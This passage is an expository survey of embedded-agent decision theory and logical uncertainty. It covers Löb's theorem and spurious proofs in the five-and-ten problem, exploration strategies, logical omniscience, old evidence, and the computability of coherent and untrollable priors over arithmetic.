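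Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, and always chooses the option with the higher value. If it chooses a₀, it knows that it does, so it knows that a₁ is worth 1. That is more than the ½ that a₀ is worth, so it must choose a₁ instead. If it chooses a₁, it knows that a₁ is worth 0, so it must choose a₀. Either choice leads to a contradiction, so no such agent can exist.

From the outside, a₀ looks like the easy choice, because any deterministic agent that takes a₁ gets nothing. But an agent that reliably takes a₀ is turning down a₁, even though a₁ is then worth 1 under the rules of the offer. It can't know this and also always choose the more valuable option.

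The agent can avoid the contradiction by choosing at random. Suppose it tosses a fair coin, and the payoff of a₁ depends on a separate run of its program with a separate toss. Then a₁ is worth ½ on average, the same as a₀, and the agent has no reason to change its mind. Reflective oracles, devices that answer questions about programs that may themselves use the device, also randomise to avoid contradictions. Oesterheld and colleagues think it implausible that rationality should require an agent to randomise. They instead drop the assumption that the agent is logically omniscient, and their boundedly rational inductive agents learn from experience to take a₀ almost every time.

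### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Self-knowledge can also make an agent choose badly even when it leads to no contradiction. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about getting more money, so it should take the $10.

An agent that already knows which bill it will take can have trouble evaluating the other one. If it is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability 0 to taking the $10. To calculate the expected utility of taking the $10, it has to divide by this probability. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

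Agents that rely on proofs have a stranger problem, which comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P stand for "P is provable in Peano arithmetic" and → for "implies".

**Löb's theorem:** if Peano arithmetic proves □P → P, then it proves P.

This is surprising because it seems that Peano arithmetic should always be able to prove □P → P. If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, then □P → P is true for every sentence P. But by Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P only when it can also prove P. According to an article in Inference, Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, who had asked about a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is provable. For that sentence, □P → P follows from the equivalence, so Peano arithmetic proves it and, by Löb's theorem, also proves the sentence.

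One proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, a consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves □P → P but doesn't prove P. We can then add "P is false" as a new axiom without creating a contradiction. The extended theory proves □P → P and that P is false, so it proves that P is not provable in Peano arithmetic. This is equivalent to the consistency of the extended theory. So the extended theory is consistent and proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

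Demski and Garrabrant apply Löb's theorem to an agent that has the source code of both itself and its world. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it receives. The world's program is simple: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

"If A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y."

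It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the $10. This seems reasonable, because we would expect it to find no proof that the $5 is better. But let P be the sentence "If A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0."

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, its code makes it take the $5, so A = 5.
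3. The world's program then gives U = 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. Since A = 5, the condition "A = 10" is false. In logic, an if-then sentence with a false condition counts as true, so "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true.
5. Both halves of P are true, so P is true. Therefore □P → P.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only logic and the source code of the two programs, so Peano arithmetic can prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves P.
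8. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and P is true, but only because the agent takes the $5. More thinking won't correct the mistake, because the agent has not proved anything false. The agent will also never see what taking the $10 would have paid.

Lines 2 and 8 assume that the agent searches long enough to find the proof. A real agent has to stop at some point, and the ordinary version of Löb's theorem ignores the length of proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources, so a time limit doesn't automatically protect an agent from this kind of reasoning.

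The agent's code treats the two bills differently, since it takes the $10 by default but a proof can make it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first one that gives values for both bills. This agent takes the $10 in the simple world above, where the correct values are very easy to prove. But if the world's program is more complicated and still pays the same amounts, the correct proof may be long, while a spurious proof can stay short because it doesn't require analysing the program.

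People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might conclude that they would have to be blind to take the $5. This belief is absurd but harmless, because they still take the $10. The proof-searching agent has an equally absurd belief about the $10, which leads it to take the $5 instead.

### Attempts to repair the agent

Hiding the agent's source code from its proof search would block line 2. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* objects that this restores a Cartesian barrier between the agent's decision process and everything else. The agent would no longer be reasoning about itself as part of the world.

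The agent could instead ignore any proof about its own action. In comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Garrabrant describes a case where this isn't enough. The agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they take different bills. By Löb's theorem, the agent may be able to prove that its twin takes the $5. It could then prove, without using any proof about its own action, that taking the $10 pays nothing.

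Garrabrant also discusses the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it will take some action does something else. Given enough time, an agent with this rule can prove the correct value of each bill. But the rule depends on the agent noticing every proof about what it will do. An agent that searches less thoroughly might miss a proof of "I take the $5" but find a proof of "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", and the spurious argument could continue from there.

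Another suggestion is to make the agent slightly uncertain about which action it will take, since no agent can be sure that its hardware will work perfectly. This avoids dividing by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that the resulting beliefs may still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to turn out badly, because damaged circuits would cause many other problems. If it keeps going left for this reason, it never learns whether the right path is better.

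A stronger repair, called epsilon-exploration, is to have the agent take a random action with some small probability ε, so that it occasionally tries every action. If it explored by taking the $10 in 1% of 10,000 rounds, it would see about 100 times that this action yields $10. Line 2 of the spurious proof would also fail, because finding a proof of P would no longer guarantee that the agent takes the $5.

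The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about what taking the $10 would pay in ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Garrabrant notes in his comments that exploration can also be dangerous because some actions are irreversible. For example, an agent that explores by shutting itself off can't use what it learns.

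An agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration even when exploring is safe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores this way applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer, who is either an excellent judge of character or able to read the agent's source code, wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A rare, random theft might work out well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might not think a single lapse was worth punishing. The agent could then learn that stealing is a good choice. But if it made stealing its normal choice, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it.

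## Why does standard probability theory leave no room for doubt about a computation?

The program with a minute to choose between $40 and the $100 ticket needs a probability for "odd". The standard axioms of probability don't allow ½, the obvious choice. If a program stops, they require any claim about its output to have probability 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

### From the axioms to logical omniscience

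Probability theory usually deals with sets of outcomes, but logicians also state its axioms for sentences. Hosni and Landes (2023), in *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability*, give three:

1. A sentence that is true whatever happens has probability 1, and a contradiction has probability 0.
2. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
3. If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is P(A) + P(B).

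As Hosni and Landes mention, the list is slightly redundant, because the second axiom follows from the others. If A implies B, then B is true exactly when either A is true or B is true without A. These cases exclude each other, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). The last term can't be negative, so P(B) is at least P(A). The axiom is also hard to dispute. "The output is divisible by 4" implies "the output is even", so anyone who gives the first sentence a probability of 30% should give the second at least 30%.

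Now suppose the ticket's program outputs an odd number. Peano arithmetic can prove this by retracing the program's steps. Anything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic still follows when another statement is added to them, so given the axioms, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the output is odd". By the second axiom of probability, "the output is odd" is then at least as probable as "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1, so it must also have probability 1. If the output is even, the same argument gives "even" probability 1 and "odd" probability 0. This holds however long the computation is. Garrabrant and colleagues give this derivation for a digit of π and trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

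A reasoner with coherent probabilities can still doubt some mathematical sentences, but only those that its axioms neither prove nor disprove. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the example of someone who accepts Peano arithmetic but is unsure whether it is consistent, which its axioms can't prove. The reasoner can't have this kind of doubt about a sentence that a year of squaring would settle.

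The derivation works only if "implies" covers everything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, whether or not anyone has found the proof. If it covered only what follows from the way "and", "or" and "not" join sentences, "1 + 1 = 2" would imply nothing about the ticket. Most attempts to make room for logical uncertainty narrow the meaning of "implies".

### Betting against someone who knows the theorem

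The traditional reason for obeying the probability axioms is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls a person's degrees of belief coherent if no series of bets in accordance with them would lose in every possible state of the world.

Suppose the program would pay 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if the output is odd. A bookmaker who has spent the year squaring knows that the output is even and sells the program the share. The program loses 50 cents in every state of the world in which arithmetic holds, so this one bet is a Dutch book. Any price above 0 would also guarantee a loss, but the program can't know that without doing the squarings.

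But a bookmaker who has peeked at a tossed coin can win just as reliably, and no one thinks this makes the other bettor irrational. Hosni and Landes recall Émile Borel's point that it makes perfect sense to be uncertain about a coin that has already landed. In both bets, the result was fixed beforehand and only the bookmaker knew it. They differ because the standard theory counts "heads" as a possible state even when the coin shows tails, but doesn't count "odd" as a possible state when the output is even. The Dutch book argument therefore doesn't independently show that doubt about a computation is irrational, because it relies on a list of possible states that leaves out all the wrong answers.

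Ian Hacking's 1967 paper *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* changed the list of possible states by counting a state as possible for a person if they don't know that it is false. Someone can know A, and know that A implies B, and still not know B because they haven't made the inference. A sure loss then counts against a bettor only if they know enough to foresee it. Paying 60 cents for "odd" and 60 cents for "even" would still be irrational, since the bettor knows that the output is odd or even. Paying 50 cents for "odd" alone is fine until the bettor has done the squarings.

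This weakening is sensible but permits too much. A reasoner that has proved nothing about the output could assign 97% to "odd" and still pass the test. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about Hacking's proposal and similar ones, which relax the second axiom until someone proves the implication but don't specify what the probabilities should be before then. Their own theory, logical induction, requires that no bettor can win without limit using a strategy that a polynomial-time program can carry out.

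### Why "unknown" is not enough

Sorting logical facts into true, false and unknown, without giving them probabilities, fails as soon as an agent's decision depends on an unknown one. Suppose an agent can choose between 0.6 units of utility for certain and a bet that pays 1 if the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1 and nothing if it is 0. The agent can't feasibly work out the digit, because even the formula that skips the earlier digits would require adding more than 10⁹⁹ terms.

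An agent can't choose between the options just by labelling the truth "unknown". If it always took the certain amount when the truth was unknown, it would take 0.6, which seems right, but it would also take 0.01. A sensible agent must switch to the bet at some point as the certain amount falls. If it switches at 0.5, it behaves exactly like an agent that gives the digit a probability of ½.

Some philosophers, including Declan Smithies, regard logical omniscience as a requirement of ideal rationality. On this view, the theory is sound and limited reasoners fall short of it. But the ideal gives the agent no usable advice here. An omniscient agent would take the bet if the digit is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. An agent that tried to imitate this by guessing the digit and treating the guess as certain would do worse than one that kept its probability at ½. Suppose it faced many such choices, each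 about a different digit, and guessed no better than chance. It would take the 0.6 about half the time and a bet worth 0.5 on average the other half, for an average of about 0.55 per choice instead of the 0.6 it could have had every time.

Leonard Savage, one of the main founders of the standard theory, raised a similar worry in 1967. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to follow the theory fully, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the resources that thinking uses. He suspected that this would lead to paradox but could not prove it.

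Garber has a different objection to the ideal, that it treats ignorance of logic as irrational but ignorance of anything else as merely unfortunate. He finds this absurd, and thinks that not knowing the first prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress has.

### What the probability of a settled fact measures

The digit is already either 0 or 1, but a reasoner can still be unsure which, and a degree of belief describes how much the reasoner has found out about it. If probability were a property of the digit itself, it would have to be 0 or 1. Two people can give different probabilities to the same digit without disagreeing about arithmetic, just as two card players can give different probabilities to the same face-down card.

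A related objection is that we are treating a deterministic computation as a random experiment. Prime numbers are a good test of this objection because their probabilities come from counting. Suppose a reasoner knows the definition of some whole number N, and knows that N is close to 10¹⁰⁰, but hasn't worked out any of its digits. By the prime number theorem, about 1 in ln N of the numbers around N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. For N close to 10¹⁰⁰, that is about 1 in 230. Yuan considers this a reasonable guess for the chance that N is prime before anyone has tested any divisors.

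The reasoner then works out the last digit of N and finds that it is one of 1, 3, 7 and 9. Every large prime ends in one of these, because any other ending makes the number divisible by 2 or 5. Four numbers in ten have such an ending, so Bayes' rule gives:

P(prime | ending) = P(ending | prime) × P(prime) / P(ending) = 1 × (1/230) / 0.4 ≈ 1/92

If the reasoner next finds that N isn't divisible by 3, a third of the remaining candidates drop out and the chance rises to about 1 in 61. If it also finds that N isn't divisible by 7, the chance rises to about 1 in 53. A full primality test would take it to 0 or 1. The reasoner has learned nothing about the physical world and has never assumed that N was picked at random. The figure of 1 in 230 is the proportion of primes among numbers near 10¹⁰⁰, and the reasoner uses it because it can't yet tell N apart from those numbers in any relevant way.

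N belongs to many groups, and the share of primes differs between them. It is among the numbers near 10¹⁰⁰, among those that end in 7, and in the smallest group of all, which contains only N. The share of primes in that last group is exactly 0 or 1, as the objector wants the probability to be, but the reasoner doesn't know which. In practice it uses the narrowest group whose share it knows. Garrabrant and colleagues trace a principle of this kind back at least to Savage's 1967 paper: without anything better to go on, a reasoner should give a claim a probability that matches how often similar claims are true.

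Counting how many similar claims are true is hard to do for a major conjecture, because it isn't clear which claims are similar to it or how many of them are true. In a comment on Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield notes that mathematicians rely heavily on analogies in such cases. He quotes John Morgan's account of the Poincaré conjecture. According to Morgan, experts had no consensus on the conjecture until William Thurston made it part of a much broader one. The evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but it persuaded the experts that Poincaré's was true.

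It can also be unclear whether someone has worked out a fact or only described it. Aaronson's essay on complexity, which became a book chapter in 2013, uses the example of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, the largest prime known when he wrote it. "The smallest prime above 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" also describes exactly one number, but nobody would have said they knew that prime. Aaronson attributes the difference to running time. People had a provably fast method for writing out the digits of the first number but not the second. This helps explain what it means to know a logical fact, but it doesn't provide a degree of belief for someone who doesn't know it.

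### Old evidence

Logical omniscience also makes it difficult to describe ordinary scientific reasoning. In 1915 Einstein supported his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayes' rule gives this argument no force. If the evidence e is already known, P(e) is 1, and so is P(e | h) for any new hypothesis h. Therefore:

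P(h | e) = 1 × P(h) / 1 = P(h)

This is the problem of old evidence. Garber argues that Einstein's confidence rose because he learned that the theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient scientist could never learn such a thing, because they would see everything a hypothesis implied as soon as they thought of it, and their initial probability would already take all of it into account. Garber accepts that old evidence sometimes shouldn't raise confidence in a hypothesis, such as when someone designed the hypothesis to fit that evidence.

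So the theory needs to describe how a scientist learns a logical fact. One approach treats coherence as a goal rather than a requirement at every moment. Good's *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950) sets out a theory that applies precise rules to subjective judgments. He later wrote of "evolving" probabilities, which can change through thinking alone, as a chess player's do while studying a position. In Garber's version of this approach, someone who learns that h implies e sets P(e | h) to 1 and adjusts their other beliefs to restore coherence.

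Garber finds this inadequate for two main reasons. It doesn't determine what happens to P(h), since some ways of restoring coherence raise it, some lower it and some leave it unchanged. It also doesn't help with the problem of old evidence, because P(e | h) was already 1.

Garber's own solution is to apply Bayes' rule to the sentence "h implies e". This requires the sentence to have a probability between 0 and 1 beforehand, which coherence seems to forbid. Garber avoids this problem by changing what the theory is for. He pictures a hand-held calculator that a scientist uses for one problem at a time, rather than a scientific robot that can express every thought in one ideal language. The scientist enters a short list of sentences, and the calculator treats each of them, including "h implies e", as a unit with no internal structure. Each way of marking the sentences true or false is a possible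 state. Coherence then requires certainty only about combinations that are true on every marking, such as "h or not h".

So that "implies" keeps some of its meaning, Garber adds a rule that anyone certain of both h and "h implies e" must also be certain of e. He proves that even with this rule, nearly all sentences of the form "A implies B" can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. In his numerical example, the scientist is certain of e and divides the rest of their belief like this:

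| | h implies e | h does not imply e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The initial probability of h is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When the scientist discovers that h implies e, this eliminates the right-hand column, and the probability of h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

This shows that old evidence can support a new theory, but not that it must. If we change the four numbers to 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, reading along the rows, the probability of h still starts at 0.4 and the scientist still obeys Garber's rule, but the same discovery lowers it to 0.25. Garber leaves it to historians to check whether scientists like Einstein had beliefs that would make such a discovery raise the theory's probability.

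Corfield's comment gives a mathematical example where the rise is easier to justify. Someone has worked out a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure it is right. A friend tells them that it gives the correct area for a flat ring when the height is zero. A correct formula would certainly pass this check. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and passes anyway at 0.1, so the new probability that it is right is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. The person already knew the area of a ring, and has learned only that their formula agrees with it.

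Philosophers still disagree about Garber's solution. In 1990, Ellery Eells agreed with the general idea behind replies of this kind, that rational scientists don't know every logical relation among the propositions they consider and that discovering one gives them new evidence. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that the approach can't solve the problem and that standard Bayesian theory already has a straightforward solution. Later versions allow the hypothesis to explain the evidence without strictly implying it, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises these as either unsound or under-motivated. The dispute is over how evidence confirms theories, and it doesn't affect Garber's theorem that coherence over a short list of sentences doesn't require omniscience, so an embedded agent can use his calculator whoever is right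 about Einstein.

### Do doubts about arithmetic require impossible worlds?

If the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is 1, an agent that assigns probability ½ to "the digit is 0" seems to treat a world with different arithmetic as possible. It is hard to say what such a world would be like. Standard logic makes the problem worse, because the axioms of arithmetic, together with any sentence that contradicts them, imply every sentence. "The digit is 0" would therefore imply "this agent is owed a million dollars", and by the second axiom of probability, the agent should think it at least 50% likely that it is owed a million dollars.

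Garber's calculator avoids this conclusion. Its possible states are only ways of marking listed sentences true or false, so nobody has to imagine a circle with a different circumference. In one state, "the digit is 0" is marked true and "this agent is owed a million dollars" is marked false. The calculator contains no derivation of the second sentence from the first, and the agent could construct one only by first proving that the digit is 1. It would then rule out every state where the digit is 0, so the derivation would give it no reason to believe it is owed the money.

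Garber's agent is still omniscient about its short list, which takes a lot of computation. A list of n sentences can have up to 2ⁿ possible states. For 300 sentences, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and no known method can always avoid a search of roughly this kind. Adding a sentence to the list can also introduce logical connections that the agent then has to respect.

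In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, the logician Haim Gaifman described a reasoner that assigns probabilities to a restricted set of arithmetical sentences. The probabilities have to respect only those proofs whose every line is in the set. A theorem can therefore have a probability below 1 if its shortest proof uses sentences outside the set. If the reasoner enlarges the set to include that proof, the theorem's probability has to rise to 1, even though the reasoner has observed nothing new.

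## Which demands on probabilities for mathematical statements can be met together?

Gaifman's reasoner considers only a limited set of sentences at a time. A more general method would give a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, and philosophers and logicians have proposed many things that such a method should do. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 demands from the literature, and much of the theory concerns a conflict between four of them:

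1. Computability: a program can work out the probabilities, or at least produce estimates that eventually settle on them.
2. Coherence: the probabilities respect all logical relations, with every theorem at 1 and every contradiction at 0.
3. Non-dogmatism: no sentence has probability 1 without a proof or 0 without a disproof, since Bayes' rule can never move a probability away from 0 or 1.
4. Gaifman's condition: as a reasoner confirms more and more instances of a universal claim, its probability for the claim approaches 1.

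"This program never stops" is a universal claim, because it means that for every number n, the program is still running after n steps. A reasoner can check the claim for any single n by running the program for n steps. If the program runs forever, Gaifman's condition requires a reasoner who keeps watching it to become almost certain that it will never stop.

### No program can be coherent over Peano arithmetic

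Coherence requires certainty about the output of every program that stops. No program can achieve this, however slow it is.

If a program could compute coherent probabilities to any accuracy we like, we could use it to build a sorter. Given a sentence, the sorter computes its probability to within ¼ and outputs "yes" if the result is above ½ and "no" otherwise. It always finishes. It outputs "yes" for every provable sentence, since those have probability 1, and "no" for every refutable sentence (one whose negation is provable), since those have probability 0. Its output for any other sentence doesn't matter.

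We can write a program D that obtains its own code, as Kleene's recursion theorem allows, and runs the sorter on the sentence "D outputs 1". D outputs 0 if the sorter outputs "yes", and 1 if the sorter outputs "no". Either way D stops, so Peano arithmetic can prove what it outputs. The sentence is therefore refutable if the sorter outputs "yes" and provable if it outputs "no". The sorter is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist, and neither can a program that computes coherent probabilities.

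Coherent probabilities might still be computable in a weaker sense. They are approximable if a program can print, for each sentence, an endless series of estimates that converges to the sentence's probability, even if the program never indicates how close the estimates are.

### Gaifman's condition and the definition of truth

Gaifman proposed his condition in 1964, and in 1982 he and Marc Snir built a theory of probability on it for languages that combine arithmetic with statements about the physical world. In symbols, for a claim ψ about whole numbers:

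P(ψ(x) for every x) = the limit, as n grows, of P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n))

The universal claim implies all of its instances, so its probability given ψ(0), …, ψ(n) is P(ψ(x) for every x) divided by P(ψ(0) and … and ψ(n)). Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator as n grows, so the fraction approaches 1 if the universal claim's prior probability is above 0.

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves that if probabilities are coherent over Peano arithmetic and satisfy Gaifman's condition, every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 and every false one has probability 0. The proof starts with sentences that a finite calculation can settle, for which coherence alone guarantees these values. It then considers sentences of the form "some number has property ψ". If such a sentence is true, one of its instances has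 probability 1, so the whole sentence does too. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does every finite list of instances joined by "or". By Gaifman's condition, the whole sentence then has probability 0 too. "Every number has property ψ" is the negation of "some number lacks property ψ", so the same argument covers it. Repeating these steps extends the result to sentences of any complexity.

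A reasoner with these probabilities would know every truth of arithmetic, including those that nobody can prove. Alfred Tarski proved, in his theorem on the undefinability of truth, that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If one did, we could use a trick like the one in a quine to write a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. Arithmetic therefore can't define Gaifman and Snir's probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then be a definition of truth. Arithmetic can define many things that no program can compute, such as which programs stop, and it can define anything approximable, so these probabilities aren't even approximable.

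Gaifman and Snir were aware of this. They proved that the probabilities of simple statements about the physical world, those without "every" or "some", determine all the others. They proposed counting a set of probabilities as definable if arithmetic can define the probabilities of these simple statements. Mercier and colleagues reply that this removes the reason for including arithmetic, since the probabilities that must be definable then include none for arithmetical claims.

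Mercier and colleagues also show that Gaifman's condition can't be dropped by itself in this framework, because Gaifman and Snir consider only worlds whose numbers are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on, and this assumption implies the condition. They therefore replace truth in all such worlds with provability, which leaves ordinary coherence over Peano arithmetic.

Some probabilities of this weaker kind are approximable. For example, we can go through all sentences in a fixed order and accept each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case we accept its negation. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. A program can approximate these probabilities by accepting sentences provisionally and revising its choices whenever it finds a refutation. We can get probabilities between 0 and 1 by taking a weighted average of the results from several orders.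 For instance, if one order starts with "Peano arithmetic is consistent" and another starts with its negation, weighting the two equally gives consistency a probability of ½.

Mercier and colleagues prove that coherent probabilities can't be easier to compute than this. In particular, no program can produce estimates that only rise towards the right values, which would make each estimate a guaranteed lower bound. They find the result unsatisfying. Statisticians also rely on methods that are only guaranteed to work in the long run, but they usually know something about how quickly the errors shrink, and here there is no such guarantee.

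### Two priors that each give up a demand

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner starts with. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines one using a theory that grows at random. We start with an empty list, or with the axioms of Peano arithmetic if we want beliefs about arithmetic. We then draw sentences at random, with shorter ones generally more likely, and add each one to the list unless it contradicts what is already there. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up on the list.

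These probabilities are coherent. A provable sentence never contradicts the list, so it will eventually join the list, while a refutable one never can. If A implies B and A is on the list, no sentence that contradicts B can join, so B eventually will. The prior is also non-dogmatic, because any sentence consistent with the axioms might be the first one drawn.

Nobody can run this process exactly, because no program can always determine whether a list is consistent. Demski approximates it by searching for contradictions for a limited time, removing the latest sentence if the search finds a contradiction, and repeating the whole process with longer and longer time limits. The fraction of runs in which a sentence appears before its negation approaches the sentence's probability.

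The prior fails Gaifman's condition. Consider a program that searches for a proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the program will never stop, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms can't prove this. "The program eventually stops" could then be the first sentence drawn, so it has a positive probability. However long a reasoner watched the program run, the reasoner's probability for "never stops" would stay below some fixed limit less than 1. Demski remarks that this fits the meaning of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. In other words, it is sensible to be less than certain of consistency, but the condition fails just as badly whether the limit is 60% or 99.9%.

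In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues keep Gaifman's condition. They also want to avoid probabilities of 0 and 1, but they have to compromise because the condition demands certainty about some claims that have no proof. In principle, we can satisfy both the condition and this weakened demand by considering only worlds in which every object has a name. For each sentence true in at least one such world, we choose one of those worlds and give it a positive weight. Every universal claim that could be true in such a world then starts with a probability above 0, which approaches 1 as we learn that its instances are true. Hutter and colleagues prove that priors meeting all their criteria exist, but the prior they define isn't even approximable.

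This follows from a theorem that Will Sawin and Demski proved at a workshop in July 2013 and that MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced. If a program's estimates settle on a final probability for each sentence, and these final probabilities satisfy Gaifman's condition, then some true sentences get arbitrarily low final probabilities. The theorem assumes very little coherence, and we can prove a version of it with another diagonal argument.

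Let q be a program that obtains its own code, and let S be the sentence "q stops on every input". On input n, q checks the estimates for S, starting from the nth, and stops when it finds one below 1/n.

If q ran forever on some input n, every estimate for S from the nth onwards would be at least 1/n, and so would the final probability of S. But "q runs forever on input n" would then be a true universal claim, so by Gaifman's condition its final probability would be 1. Since it contradicts S, the final probability of S would have to be 0. S can't have a final probability that is both 0 and at least 1/n, so q stops on every input, and S is true. But q stops on input n only if some estimate for S from the nth onwards is below 1/n. This happens for every n, so the estimates must settle on 0.

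S is true but has probability 0, and updating by Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. An approximable method must therefore either violate Gaifman's condition or permanently assign probability 1 to some false statements. Demski's prior and logical induction both violate the condition.

### Why the order of proofs matters

Approximating Demski's prior involves repeatedly generating random theories. A simpler approach would start with a computable prior that, much like Garber's calculator, follows only the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It would then treat each newly proved theorem as evidence and update every other probability by Bayes' rule.

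Demski explains in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can manipulate such a reasoner without telling it anything false. The simplest version of the argument is mainly due to Garrabrant. Let a be any sentence the reasoner is uncertain about. Some theorem t has a probability of at most ½ given a. If every theorem had a probability above ½ given a, every refutable sentence would have one below ½, and a program could use these probabilities to sort provable sentences from refutable ones, which no program can do. The manipulator finds such a t and shows the reasoner a proof of "a implies t", which is a theorem because t is.

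Suppose a has a probability of 0.5, and t has a probability of 0.4 given a. The reasoner's beliefs are then:

| Possibility | Before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| a and t | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| a and not t | 0.3 | 0 |
| not a | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The proof rules out "a and not t" and keeps the other possibilities in the same proportion, so the probability of a falls from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Each proof of this kind at least halves the odds on a, so ten of them reduce even odds to less than 1 in 1,000. The manipulator can then do the same to "not a", which drives the probability of a back up, and can keep alternating as long as a is neither proved nor refuted. *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* points out that this works even if each proof has less effect than the last, as long as the ratios by which they change the odds multiply to zero.

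Mathematicians sometimes doubt an assumption more after learning that it has a surprising consequence. For example, the axiom of choice implies that a ball can be split into finitely many pieces that fit together into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox), and learning this might reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But the Bayesian reasoner has no protection against a long run of such surprises. The probability of a may never settle if a is unprovable, and even if a is provable, the reasoner may be almost certain that it is false just before seeing the proof. Demski is less concerned about malicious informants than about reasoners who mislead themselves through the order in which they happen to look for proofs.

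### A prior that resists manipulation

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (Demski, 2018) describes a way Sam Eisenstat found to avoid this. Like Demski's prior, Eisenstat's draws sentences at random from a fixed distribution μ, but it discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A program can check this by trying every way of marking the sentences' parts true or false, so it can compute the prior to any accuracy, which isn't possible with Demski's.

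Eisenstat treats the random sequence as a model of the order in which the reasoner will learn things. If the tenth proof the reasoner sees is of a sentence s, it updates on "s is the tenth sentence in the sequence", not only on "s is true".

This limits what a manipulator can do. As long as nothing announced so far has settled x, the next draw has a chance of at least μ(x) of being x and at least μ(not x) of being "not x", so the probability of x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not x). If μ(x) is 1% and μ(not x) is 0.5%, no sequence of proofs that leaves x unsettled can push the probability of x below 1% or above 99.5%.

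The probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. We can choose a finite set of sentences, including x and "not x", large enough that the random sequence will almost certainly reach x or "not x" before it draws anything outside the set. A finite set has finitely many logical relations among its members, so after some point the reasoner has seen every such relation it will ever see. Later proofs can then hardly change the probability of x. If the reasoner eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, its final probabilities are coherent over Peano arithmetic, and they depend only on which sentences it saw, not on their order. This is consistent with the impossibility proof, because the probabilities are computable only at finite stages, when they are not yet coherent.

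The protection is weak for most sentences. The values of μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 1% or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that a manipulator can still move the probabilities of the others across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. The prior also always models the next sentence as a draw from μ, subject to consistency. If someone has been selecting proofs to make x look bad, the prior doesn't adjust to predict more of the same.

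### Two partial successes in 2016

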